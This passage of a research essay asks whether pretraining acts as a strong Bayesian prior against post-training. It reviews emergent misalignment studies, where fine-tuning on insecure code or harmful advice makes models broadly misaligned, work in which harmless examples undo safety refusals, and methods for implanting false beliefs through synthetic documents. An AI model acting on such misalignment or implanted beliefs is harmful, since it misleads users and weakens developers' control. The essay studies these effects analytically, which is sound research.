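Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips. We can ask it for the probability that the next flip is heads, or we can let it make up the next 24 flips and then ask about the one after that. The made-up flips contain no information about the real coin, so the two answers should be equal when averaged over many runs. If they differ, the model has changed its prediction based on flips it made up.

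Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models of that period. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 made-up ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 made-up flips, failures were much more common. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task written in words, in which a symptom made a disease more likely. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

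The failures on long sequences are the least damaging. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps, even if it otherwise updates perfectly. Falck and colleagues expected such errors, so they put more weight on short sequences. The failures with normally distributed numbers are harder to excuse. As the number of flips increased, uncertainty also shrank more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than it would for a Bayesian, although Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came close to the right rate.

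*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, also used biased coins but reached a more favourable conclusion. The models often started with wrong priors about how the coin would behave, then updated them roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors to those priors.

So the mixture account is an approximation that works better for some kinds of data than for others. These tests also concern learning from a prompt, where the model's weights stay fixed. A model could pass all of them and still respond to fine-tuning in a way that is inconsistent with Bayesian updating.

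### What stays the same inside the network

*The persona selection model* reviews several studies that look inside the network to see whether post-training builds new characters or draws on old ones. Some use sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. An autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works after post-training, which suggests that the features keep much the same meaning. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the activity of post-trained models that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans.

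The essay acknowledges that this evidence may be biased. If features from pretraining are easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, researchers would mostly find the ones from pretraining.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added to the model's activations a direction that represented honesty in the original, aligned model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than before fine-tuning, and cut misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%. The fine-tuned model evidently still represented honesty in much the same way and had only become less likely to act on it. But about half of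 the misaligned answers remained, so a loss of honesty may not be the only change.

### Emergent misalignment

The financial-advice experiment and the insecure-code experiments are both examples of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines this as an increase in misaligned behaviour, caused by fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the content of the misaligned behaviour are outside the training subject. A model trained to write insecure code that inserts such code into an answer about cooking would not count.

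Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. A misalignment rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that two models with the same overall rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways, and proposes measuring eight kinds of behaviour separately.

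Six thousand examples are a minute fraction of what the model has read, yet they changed its answers on subjects that they never mention. This is still consistent with a strong prior, because even weak evidence adds up. If a malicious character were just 1% more likely than a careful one to produce each example, 6,000 independent examples would multiply the odds in its favour by about 10²⁶. A Bayesian would therefore be surprised that the model still gave aligned answers most of the time.

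One explanation is that thousands of similar vulnerabilities are mostly not independent evidence. Another is that more than two characters are possible. A character who is malicious everywhere and one who sabotages code but is otherwise kind would write the same insecure code. Coding examples can't distinguish these two, so their relative probability depends on the prior. If the prior gives some weight to both, the model will be misaligned on only some unrelated questions.

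On this reading, emergent misalignment comes from the prior as much as from the data. The fine-tuning examples rule out the careful programmer, and the prior determines how far the bad behaviour spreads. This fits earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a network learns general misalignment much more easily than misalignment confined to one subject, as described in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

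### Which prior did the small dataset override?

Post-training had already made the models in these experiments careful before the harmful fine-tuning, whereas pretraining text contains plenty of malicious characters. The fine-tuning may therefore have overridden a thin layer of safety training rather than the pretraining prior. Zhang and colleagues raise a related possibility, that the new training partly erases earlier safety training and lets patterns from pretraining reappear. If so, emergent misalignment would support the thesis that alignment is shallow.

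A better test would use a character that neither stage of training favours, such as one mentioned in *The persona selection model*. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance by stating that the United States has 38 states. Most text on the internet is modern, and no developer trains an assistant to live in the past, so the prior probability of this character must have been low. A small dataset overcame that prior because a 19th-century writer is far more likely than a modern one to use those names, and because the model had learned from old text what such a writer would believe. A small dataset can thus override a strong prior if its examples point clearly to a hypothesis the model has already learned.

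### Could the account explain any result?

In the online discussion of *The persona selection model*, one commenter objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite finding, that a language model stays friendly after training on insecure code, just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so supporters could have said that the model correctly inferred a well-meaning but poorly trained programmer. The commenter wanted them to make predictions in advance.

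One of the essay's authors replied that the experiment's code doesn't look like ordinary carelessness, because the vulnerabilities appear for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed, pointing out that developers make such mistakes every day, but conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

The objection is strongest for a single example. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a vulnerability in half of all programs and a saboteur in nearly all of them. One insecure program doubles the odds of sabotage, but carelessness is still far more likely if careless programmers are a thousand times as common as saboteurs. Ten insecure programs would make the odds about even, and twenty would make sabotage far more likely. But these proportions are guesses, and nobody has measured what a real model's prior predicts about insecure code. Until someone does, it is easier to use the account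 to explain emergent misalignment after the fact than to predict how much of it there will be.

### Testing the persona explanation

Nadaf tested the persona explanation, or "inference" account, against a rival "accumulation" account. The accumulation account holds that training changes the weights in whatever way improves performance on the narrow task, and that some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour too. The inference account implies that the model already represents the relevant character before the harmful training begins.

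To look for such a representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Only the description changed, so any difference in the model's activity came from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, this difference lay in largely the same few directions. The average overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

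Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while blocking these directions. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, whereas blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model therefore already had the representation behind the misalignment before it was fine-tuned on the harmful examples.

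It may not come from pretraining, though, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been post-trained. Blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, in which case we can learn little from it about how misalignment spreads from one subject to others.

The inference account also predicts that insecure code should cause more misalignment than the same code presented as teaching material. The results were mixed. The first training step pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers when the code was not presented as teaching material. After 375 steps, however, models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse.

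Bad advice on several subjects should also be stronger evidence of a bad character than the same amount on one subject, because a quirk limited to one subject can't explain it. Nadaf spread a fixed amount of harmful text over four subjects, which raised the log probability of misaligned answers by about 12.6 nats more than combining four separately trained models did. But a judge rated 26.9% of the answers misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single subjects, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. All these results come from one model of moderate size.

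Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model's earlier state predicts its harmlessness after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter models on different narrow datasets and compared each one's harmlessness on each question with that of the pretrained model. The correlation averaged about 0.3, which corresponds to only about 9% of the variation between questions. The internal activity that a question produced before the harmful fine-tuning was a better predictor, accounting for 20% to 50% of the variation in the later scores. The narrow datasets did not all make the same questions go wrong to nearly the same degree, as they would have if the prior alone determined the result.

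Results from a dataset of chemistry questions from an online forum are hard to reconcile with a purely persona-based explanation. One model was trained on the lowest-rated answers and another on the highest-rated. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, as the persona account predicts, but the highest-rated ones caused some too, even though popular, correct answers about chemistry are hardly evidence of malice. They might be evidence of an ordinary forum user, who is less careful than a trained assistant, or training on them might have partly weakened the model's earlier safety training.

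## What does statistics say happens when a strong prior meets conflicting data?

When there are only two characters to choose between, a strong prior delays the effect of new evidence, but enough examples eventually reverse the odds. If the unknown is a quantity instead, a strong prior and contradictory data can combine to give a confident answer that neither supports.

Suppose someone wants to estimate an average, θ, from observations that vary around it with a variance of 1. Their prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which is what a person with no other information would believe after a hundred observations averaging 0. Ten new observations then average 5. With normal distributions, the posterior mean weights each source by its number of observations:

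posterior mean = (100 × 0 + 10 × 5) / (100 + 10) ≈ 0.45

posterior standard deviation = 1/√110 ≈ 0.095

The 95% posterior interval for θ runs from 0.27 to 0.64. The prior had put 95% of its probability between −0.20 and 0.20, and the ten observations alone would give an interval from 4.4 to 5.6, so the posterior interval overlaps neither. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) calls this kind of result an undesirable compromise. The posterior doesn't reveal the conflict, because its standard deviation doesn't depend on the observed values and would have been the same if the ten observations had averaged 0.05.

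More data would move the estimate toward 5, but slowly. If further observations kept averaging 5, the estimate would reach 2.5 after 100 of them and 4.5 after 900. The 95% interval wouldn't include 5 until there were about 65,000, because the interval narrows while the estimate is still approaching 5.

### Checking for a conflict

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) describes two ways a Bayesian analysis can fail. The sampling model, which gives the probability of the data for each value of the unknown, may be wrong, so that the data are surprising whatever the value. Or the sampling model may be adequate while the prior puts most of its probability on values that make the data surprising, which Evans and Moshonov call prior-data conflict. They recommend checking the sampling model first, because more data can overcome a prior-data conflict but can't repair a wrong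 sampling model.

To check the prior, they work out what data it would lead someone to expect. In the example, the sample mean equals θ plus random error. The prior gives θ a variance of 0.01, and the error in a mean of ten observations has a variance of 0.1. Before seeing any data, the person should therefore expect a sample mean drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.11, called the prior predictive distribution. The check is the probability, under this distribution, of a result at least as improbable as the one observed:

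p = 2 [1 − Φ( |observed mean − prior mean| / √(prior variance + 1/n) )]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and n is the number of observations. A mean of 5 is about 15 standard deviations from 0, so p is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵¹.

For other models, Evans and Moshonov replace the mean with a minimal sufficient statistic, the most condensed summary of the data that keeps all the information about the unknown parameter. They prove that once this summary is known, the prior doesn't affect the probability of the remaining details of the data, so those details can't reveal a conflict with the prior.

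In one of their examples, the prior for a success rate has a mean of 20%, and ten trials produce nine successes. Under the prior, the probability of a result at least this improbable is 0.000117, which indicates a clear conflict. For one success in ten, it would have been 0.74. After the nine successes, the most probable rate rises from 17% to 39%, still well below the observed 90%.

Evans and Moshonov suggest ignoring a conflict if it makes little practical difference, which they judge by comparing the answer with the one from a noninformative prior. By their formula, 437 trials would bring the most probable success rate within 5 percentage points of the observed rate, whatever that rate was. The check would still detect the conflict, because with unlimited data it measures how far the true value lies in the tails of the prior.

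A minimal sufficient statistic is not unique, and rescaling it can change the result of this check. *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences* (Nott, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by measuring how far the data moved the person's beliefs. The simplest version computes G, the KL divergence from prior to posterior, and how often data generated from the prior predictive distribution would produce a value at least as large. In the running example, G is 10.3 nats, whereas data that matched the prior would give 0.05 nats on average. The two checks agree exactly in the normal case.

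Neither check was designed for language models. A rough equivalent would be to sample many responses from the base model, record the probability it assigns to each, and see whether the post-training examples are unusually improbable by comparison. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (Chakraborty, Nott and Evans, 2022) shows that sampling alone can be enough for scientific models whose likelihood is too hard to compute. Its method simulates data from the model, reduces each dataset to a few summary numbers, and fits a mixture of normal distributions to approximate the posterior. For language models, though, a response's probability also depends on its length, spelling and style, and nobody knows which summary would isolate the information about an assistant's character.

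The distinction between a bad prior and a bad sampling model plausibly has a counterpart in post-training. If a base model can simulate a careful assistant but rarely does, examples of careful answers conflict with its prior. The problem is more like a bad sampling model when no character the base model can simulate could have produced the examples, such as calls in a company's own tool format.

### How many observations is a prior worth?

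The prior in the running example is worth 100 observations, a number statisticians call its effective sample size. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, give a general definition. They start with a very vague prior that has the same mean, update it on m imaginary observations, and find the m at which the result is about as sharply peaked as the prior in question, measuring sharpness by the curvature of the log density. For the success rate above, the effective sample size is the sum of the prior's two parameters, 5 + 20 = 25, so the prior outweighs the data from ten trials.

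A prior's effective size also depends on the question. Morita and colleagues give the example of a planned trial of two cancer drugs given together. Doctors knew a lot about each drug alone, and those parts of the prior were worth 547 and 757 patients. They knew very little about how the drugs would interact, and that part was worth 0.01 of a patient. The prior as a whole was worth 1.5 patients, so data from the planned 60 patients would easily outweigh it.

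Pretraining could be just as uneven. Trillions of tokens may determine English grammar almost completely and still leave open how an AI assistant answers a dangerous request. Morita and colleagues were writing about clinical trials, so this is only an analogy, but it shows why the size of the corpus is not the effective size of the prior. In the first section's example, only about six refusals were enough to offset prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against the careful character.

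Under some definitions of effective sample size, including the one used in *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies*, the expected effective sample size after N new observations is the prior's plus N. This expectation is an average over the data that the prior predicts, so it may not hold when the data conflict with the prior.

Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior–likelihood discordance*, measure what a prior contributes once the data are in. They ask how many observations someone with a flat prior would need to achieve the same expected squared error. Let m be the prior's nominal size, k the number of real observations, r = m/k, and Δ the distance from the prior mean to the true value in prior standard deviations. For normal distributions, the prior is then worth

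M = m { 1 − (r + 1)(Δ² − 1) / [2(r + 1) + r(Δ² − 1)] }

M can be negative. If the true average in the running example is 5, the prior is worth −9.9 observations, which leaves the person as badly off as if they had a tenth of one observation and no prior. If the true average is 0.3, which is three prior standard deviations from zero, the prior still helps, but it is worth 14 observations rather than 100. It does harm only when the true average is more than 0.48 from zero. A strong prior can therefore be somewhat wrong and still useful, particularly when there are few data.

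### Light and heavy tails

Whether a strong prior leads to the bad compromise depends on its tails, meaning how quickly its probability falls far from the centre. A normal distribution has light tails, so it gives a value 50 standard deviations away almost no probability, and it pulls harder on the estimate the further away the data are.

*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) illustrates this with the baseball player Roberto Clemente. In 1970, Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 at-bats of the season, while the average for a group of 18 players was 26.5%. A standard analysis with a normal prior moved every player's estimate the same proportion of the way towards the group average. This improved the predictions overall but gave Clemente 29.0%, and he averaged 34.6% for the rest of the season. Widening the normal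 prior would weaken the pull towards the average equally for exceptional players and for ordinary players, whose predictions benefit from it.

Pericchi and Perez compare the normal prior with two heavier-tailed ones, the double exponential and the Cauchy. The table shows how far each of the three pulls the estimate away from the average of the ten observations above. Each prior is scaled to put half its probability within 0.067 of zero.

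| Prior | Observed average 5 | Observed average 10 | Observed average 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 | 9.1 | 45 |
| Double exponential | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cauchy | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The prior's pull on the estimate is roughly the slope of its log density at the estimate, multiplied by the variance of the data's average (0.1 here). For a normal prior, the slope keeps growing with distance from the centre. For a double exponential prior it is constant, and for a Cauchy prior it eventually falls towards zero, so the posterior follows the data when the conflict is large enough. The double exponential and Cauchy priors can still be strong when the conflict is small. In the baseball data, both pulled the estimates for players near the group average slightly more strongly than the normal prior did.

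Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi call the usual light-tailed priors "dogmatic". They point out that people often know a lot about the centre and spread of a prior but very little about its tails, even though the tails are crucial when prior and data conflict. Two people whose priors differ only in the tails can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same surprising data.

Philip Dawid studied the conditions for this kind of conflict resolution in 1973. The outcome depends on how heavy the tails of both sources are. If the data have much heavier tails than the prior, the posterior can discard the data as outliers instead. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review results for models with many parameters, but warn that these don't begin to address models as complex as those in routine use. The theory is therefore far from covering a neural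 network with billions of weights.

In simpler models, the link between priors and training methods is exact. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (Nott, Seah and colleagues, 2019) notes that in linear regression, a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the coefficients gives the most probable answer under a double exponential prior. By the same algebra, a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights acts as a normal prior, which resists changes more strongly the larger they get. A penalty that levelled off with distance would be closer to a Cauchy prior. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so the theory doesn't determine what tails its implicit prior would have.

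### Discounting old data

According to Nott, Seah and colleagues, the right response when a check finds a conflict depends on what caused the conflict. If the prior came from an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported, the obvious remedy is to correct them and form a new prior. Often, though, the statistician only suspects that the old data are less relevant than they seemed.

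The power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000, gives the old data less weight. It raises their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

power prior ∝ initial prior × P(old data | θ)^a

The old data count in full when a = 1 and not at all when a = 0. In the running example, a = 0.1 reduces the hundred old observations to ten. The estimate becomes 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which is still a narrow estimate around a value that neither source supports. With a = 0.01, the old observations count as one, and the estimate rises to 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A modest discount may therefore be too little when the conflict is severe.

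Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues came close to applying a power prior directly when they built a prior from pretrained weights for image-recognition networks and found that it worked well only after they widened it. Raising a normal density to the power a divides its variance by a, so multiplying the variance by ten is the same as counting the old data at a tenth of their weight. Lowering β in KL-regularised reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it also makes the final distribution more extreme, which a power prior doesn't do.

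A uniform discount has the same drawback as widening the prior in the baseball example. A developer wants to discount what pretraining implies about how assistants behave without discounting what it taught the model about chemistry or grammar, but a single value of *a* discounts both.

### Reserving some probability for being wrong

A robust mixture prior keeps the original prior and gives a little probability to a vaguer alternative. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* describes one for clinical trials. Its informative component is based on all the patients in earlier control groups, and its vague component carries only as much information as one of those patients.

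Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, give the formula for how the weights change. If the vague component starts with weight w, its weight after the data is

w′ = w m₁ / [(1 − w) m₀ + w m₁]

where m₀ is the probability density of the data under the original prior and m₁ is the density under the vague one. This is Bayes' rule again, with the two priors as the competing hypotheses.

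Suppose the vague component in the running example is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which carries as much information as one observation, and that its starting weight is one in a million. An observed average of 5 is about 8 × 10⁴³ times more likely under this component than under the original prior, so the component ends up with almost all the weight, and the estimate rises from 0.45 to 4.5. If the observations had averaged 0.2, they would have been more likely under the original prior, and its weight would have grown.

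The vague component's initial weight matters surprisingly little. If it starts at 10%, the two components become equally probable when the observations average 0.9. If it starts at one in a million, they become equally probable when the observations average 1.9. Even a tiny weight is enough to prevent the worst result, as long as it isn't zero.

The example also shows that a conflict can make a conclusion very sensitive to the choice of prior. Two priors that differ by one part in a million give estimates of 0.45 and 4.5. Al-Labadi and Evans prove that inferences based on how much the data change a belief are robust to the choice of prior when there is no conflict, but may not be when there is one. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the analysis with a prior that keeps some of the original information but is weak enough to remove the conflict.

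The persona account of Marks and colleagues already describes a base model as a mixture of characters. Comparing it with a robust mixture prior extends that account and shows an important difference between two ways a prior can be strong. With a single normal prior, the estimate moves slowly in both directions. Ten observations averaging 5 move it only 9% of the way from 0 to 5, and ten more averaging 0 move it back by only 0.04. With a mixture prior, the estimate can change very little and then switch abruptly, and it can switch back just as abruptly.

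Post-trained models look more like the mixture. After safety training, they refuse most dangerous requests, which would not happen if the prior had moved only 9% of the way. Yet Guo and colleagues found that a hundred harmless examples undid much of this refusal behavior, and ten safety examples restored it. The abrupt change in the prior that Arora and colleagues saw in small networks also fits, but it was to be expected because they had trained those networks on a mixture of sources. The thesis was prompted by the observation that alignment takes hold quickly and disappears quickly. If the comparison is right, this is a sign of competing hypotheses with fairly close odds.

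### Implanting false facts

A more direct test of whether strong priors resist contradictory data is to teach a model false claims that vary in how implausible they are, as Slocum and colleagues (2025) did in *Believe It or Not*. In their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, another language model writes many documents that present a false claim as true, and the target model trains on them with the ordinary prediction loss. They compared this with putting the claim in the prompt and with directly editing the weights thought to store a fact.

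A model can repeat a sentence without using it for anything else, so the researchers used three tests to measure how deeply it had absorbed each fact. They asked questions whose answers depended on the fact only indirectly, such as estimates several steps of reasoning away. They challenged the model or told it to examine its beliefs critically, to see whether it would abandon the fact. And they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to see whether the model represented the implanted fact the same way as facts it had learned in pretraining.

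Prompting and direct editing failed to implant facts deeply. Training on synthetic documents often succeeded, and the implanted facts behaved much like real knowledge. But implanted facts that contradicted basic world knowledge were brittle, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

This is what we would expect from a strong prior. The synthetic documents were a tiny fraction of what the models had read, yet they firmly established many false facts. The total volume of pretraining text was the same for every fact, so it can't explain why some took hold and others didn't. The facts differed in how strongly the rest of the model's knowledge contradicted them.

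If a claim is implausible enough, a reader could reject it no matter how many documents assert it. Suppose a reader sees thousands of documents that all assert the same surprising claim. Either the claim is true, or someone fabricated the documents. If both explanations predict the documents equally well, adding more documents doesn't change the odds between them, which stay at the ratio of their prior probabilities. Suppose the prior probability of fabrication is one in a thousand. A claim with a prior of one in a hundred is then ten times as probable as fabrication, but for a claim with a prior of one in a million, fabrication is a thousand times more probable. Rejecting the second claim resolves the conflict between prior and data in the same way as discarding an outlier. The reader can repeat what the documents assert, but treats it as information about the documents rather than the world.

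It is unclear whether language models do anything like this. The probes show that a model represents some implanted facts differently, but they do not show that it has inferred that the documents are fabricated. The brittleness could also arise simply because a false law of physics contradicts thousands of other things the model knows, and training on documents about the law may leave most of that knowledge unchanged. The model would then draw on that knowledge again whenever the law is challenged.

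The result is also only indirect evidence about alignment, because it concerns facts rather than traits. A fact can contradict the rest of what a model knows, but nothing the model knows conflicts with its being a careful assistant. Pretraining text contains plenty of careful people, so teaching a model to behave like one is probably closer to implanting a plausible fact than a false law of physics. Other traits developers want may be much less familiar from that text, such as an AI calmly accepting being shut down. A fairer test for alignment would apply the same three measures to traits, and compare those that are common in pretraining text with those that are rare.

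## How closely does real training follow Bayes' rule?

Developers who fine-tune a language model don't write down a prior or compute a posterior the way a Bayesian statistician does. The usual algorithm, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of training examples, calculates which change to the weights would most reduce the loss on that batch, and makes a small step in that direction, with the size of the step set by the learning rate. No part of this procedure represents a prior, so any resemblance to Bayesian updating is a side effect.

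### Gradient descent as sampling from a posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a learning rate that never shrinks. The weights first head towards a minimum of the loss and then wander around it, because each random batch pushes them in a slightly different direction. Eventually they spend a stable share of their time in each region, and that stable distribution can approximate a posterior. The learning rate that gives the closest match is

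ε* = 2 × (S/N) × D / Tr(C)

S is the batch size, N the number of training examples and D the number of weights. Tr(C) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights. Doubling the learning rate doubles the variance of the weights, just as discarding half the data would double the variance of a true posterior.

The result assumes that the noise in the gradient is normally distributed and varies equally throughout the region, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that the loss is roughly quadratic around the minimum. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that plain SGD samples from the posterior if the noise also has one particular strength, the same in every direction.

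This gives the pretraining account only limited support. Mandt and colleagues put the prior into the loss as an explicit term, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Their stable distribution also doesn't depend on the starting weights, except that those weights may determine which minimum training settles near. Pretrained weights could have more influence during the initial search for a minimum, but Mandt and colleagues concede that their assumptions often fail during that search. Fine-tuning that stops after one or two passes through the data may never complete it.

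In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this by training between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment. Each network started from new random weights and trained until it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set occurred. They then estimated how often networks with random weights would produce the same pattern, counting only networks that fit the training data. This second frequency is a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the untrained network. The two frequencies agreed well, even though the posterior probabilities of different patterns varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The choice of optimiser and batch size made smaller differences.

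The tasks had only two possible answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and the estimate of the posterior relied on an approximation for very wide networks. A larger limitation is that the prior was random weights, so the experiment supports treating a single training run from scratch as a rough Bayesian update but doesn't cover a second run that starts where the first one ended. A Bayesian would carry the whole posterior into the second run, whereas a developer carries over one setting of the weights, with no record of how tightly the earlier data constrained each weight.

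### Putting the old posterior back

Elastic weight consolidation restores some of that record. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, start from Bayes' rule for two independent datasets:

log P(θ | old and new data) = log P(new data | θ) + log P(θ | old data) + constant

Everything the old data taught is in the middle term, the old posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with a normal distribution centred on the weights θ* that the old task produced, and treat every weight as independent of the others. The loss for the new task becomes

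new loss + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i. Near a minimum, it measures how sharply the loss on the old task rises when that weight moves. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back toward its old value, and the spring is stiffest for the weights that mattered most to the old task.

Suppose the new data alone would move two weights from 0 to 1, each with a loss of 5(θ − 1)², and λ is 1. A weight with F = 1,000 moves only to 0.01, while one with F = 0.1 moves to 0.99. Each weight's final value is the weighted average from the previous section, with a separate effective sample size for each weight.

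Kirkpatrick and colleagues shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in three fixed ways and trained a network to recognise each version in turn. With plain SGD, the network learned each new task but forgot the earlier ones. Penalising changes to every weight equally protected the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned both. On ten Atari games, a network trained without elastic weight consolidation never learned to play more than one at a time. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed on small image tasks that the method greatly reduces forgetting and slightly slows new learning.

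Even this method is only partly Bayesian. If the losses and the Fisher information are summed over all examples, Bayes' rule sets the penalty weight λ to 1, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for the value that worked best on the Atari games. The need for the method is also evidence that ordinary training, which has no such penalty, forgets what it learned earlier.

### Order, repetition and step size

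Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information. For such data, Bayes' rule multiplies together one likelihood per example, so the order makes no difference and each example counts once. Gradient training violates both conditions, as a model with a single weight shows. Let the weight θ estimate an average, and let each observation x move it by

θ ← θ + η (x − θ)

with a learning rate η of 0.1. After a million observations of 0 and then 30 of 5, θ is 4.8. A Bayesian with a flat prior would say 0.00015. If the 30 observations of 5 come first, the Bayesian's answer is the same, but θ ends at practically zero.

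A Bayesian whose prior is worth n observations moves the estimate 1/(n + 1) of the distance to the next observation. A learning rate η of 0.1 therefore gives everything seen so far the weight of nine observations, whether there were a hundred or a trillion. If η shrank in proportion to 1/n, the rule would reproduce the Bayesian average exactly. But the developer chooses the learning rate for fine-tuning and need not base it on the amount of pretraining.

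Training also departs from Bayes' rule when data is repeated. A second pass through the 30 observations of 5 moves θ from 4.8 to 4.99, although a Bayesian would learn nothing from reading the same data twice. Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw safety fall and then recover over five passes through the same harmless datasets, whereas exact Bayesian updating would have produced no change after the first pass.

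A network with billions of weights won't forget as completely as this one, because much of what it has learned depends on weights that the new examples hardly affect. Recent data also doesn't necessarily outweigh earlier data. Tice and colleagues suspect that some tendencies learned early in training are unusually hard to overwrite, which would be another way for the order of the data to affect the result.

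### How one model can both forget and resist

Catastrophic forgetting is the sudden loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. It is the opposite of too strong a prior, because the old data count for too little. Both failures can happen in one model, since the gradient depends only on the new examples. Suppose these are refusals of dangerous requests in ordinary English. Once the model predicts them well, the loss is close to its minimum and there is little pressure to change how the model answers the same requests in an unusual format, so the old behaviour can survive there. Meanwhile, some of the weights that changed may also have helped the model recall facts about Peruvian cooking. The new examples don't test those facts, so the model may lose them.

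Forgetting could also explain why alignment is fragile, without any pull from pretraining. By the time a user fine-tunes a released model, the safety examples are old data too, so a hundred new examples may damage what the model learned from the safety examples in the same way as they damage its knowledge. This would fit the results of Guo and colleagues, whose Llama model lost general knowledge along with most of its refusals.

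In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting by comparing almost 30 models with the versions they were trained from, on close to 100 sets of questions. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it, because an average score can hide such losses behind gains elsewhere. They also corrected for lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random between two options both before and after training will appear to have forgotten 25% of the questions, because the first guess will be right and the second wrong that often.

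They call forgetting moderate if it affects 10% to 20% of questions, and low or high outside that range.

| Training | Forgetting | Newly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, worst for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, moderate for knowledge, high for culture | Many, mainly in maths and logic |
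| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few, except in maths |
| The same, much data | Mixed, and high after narrow training on code | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. These losses are much smaller than the literature on catastrophic forgetting had suggested, and some may not be losses of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained on code might answer a question about US presidents and then continue with a program in which the answer appeared again, which made its real answer hard to extract. Other models ignored the lettered options and gave a number. Real post-training thus falls between the two extremes, because the models kept most of what they knew but lost answers on subjects about which the new data contained little or no evidence.

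### Reinforcement learning without the penalty

The exact Bayesian result for reinforcement learning depends on the KL penalty, which many developers now leave out. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed two well-known training recipes and removed it to avoid constraining what the model could learn. Other papers keep it, including *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026), which trains a model to retrieve and use written skills. Without the penalty, training on a 1-or-0 reward treats all correct answers equally, so the model could in principle end up far from where it began.

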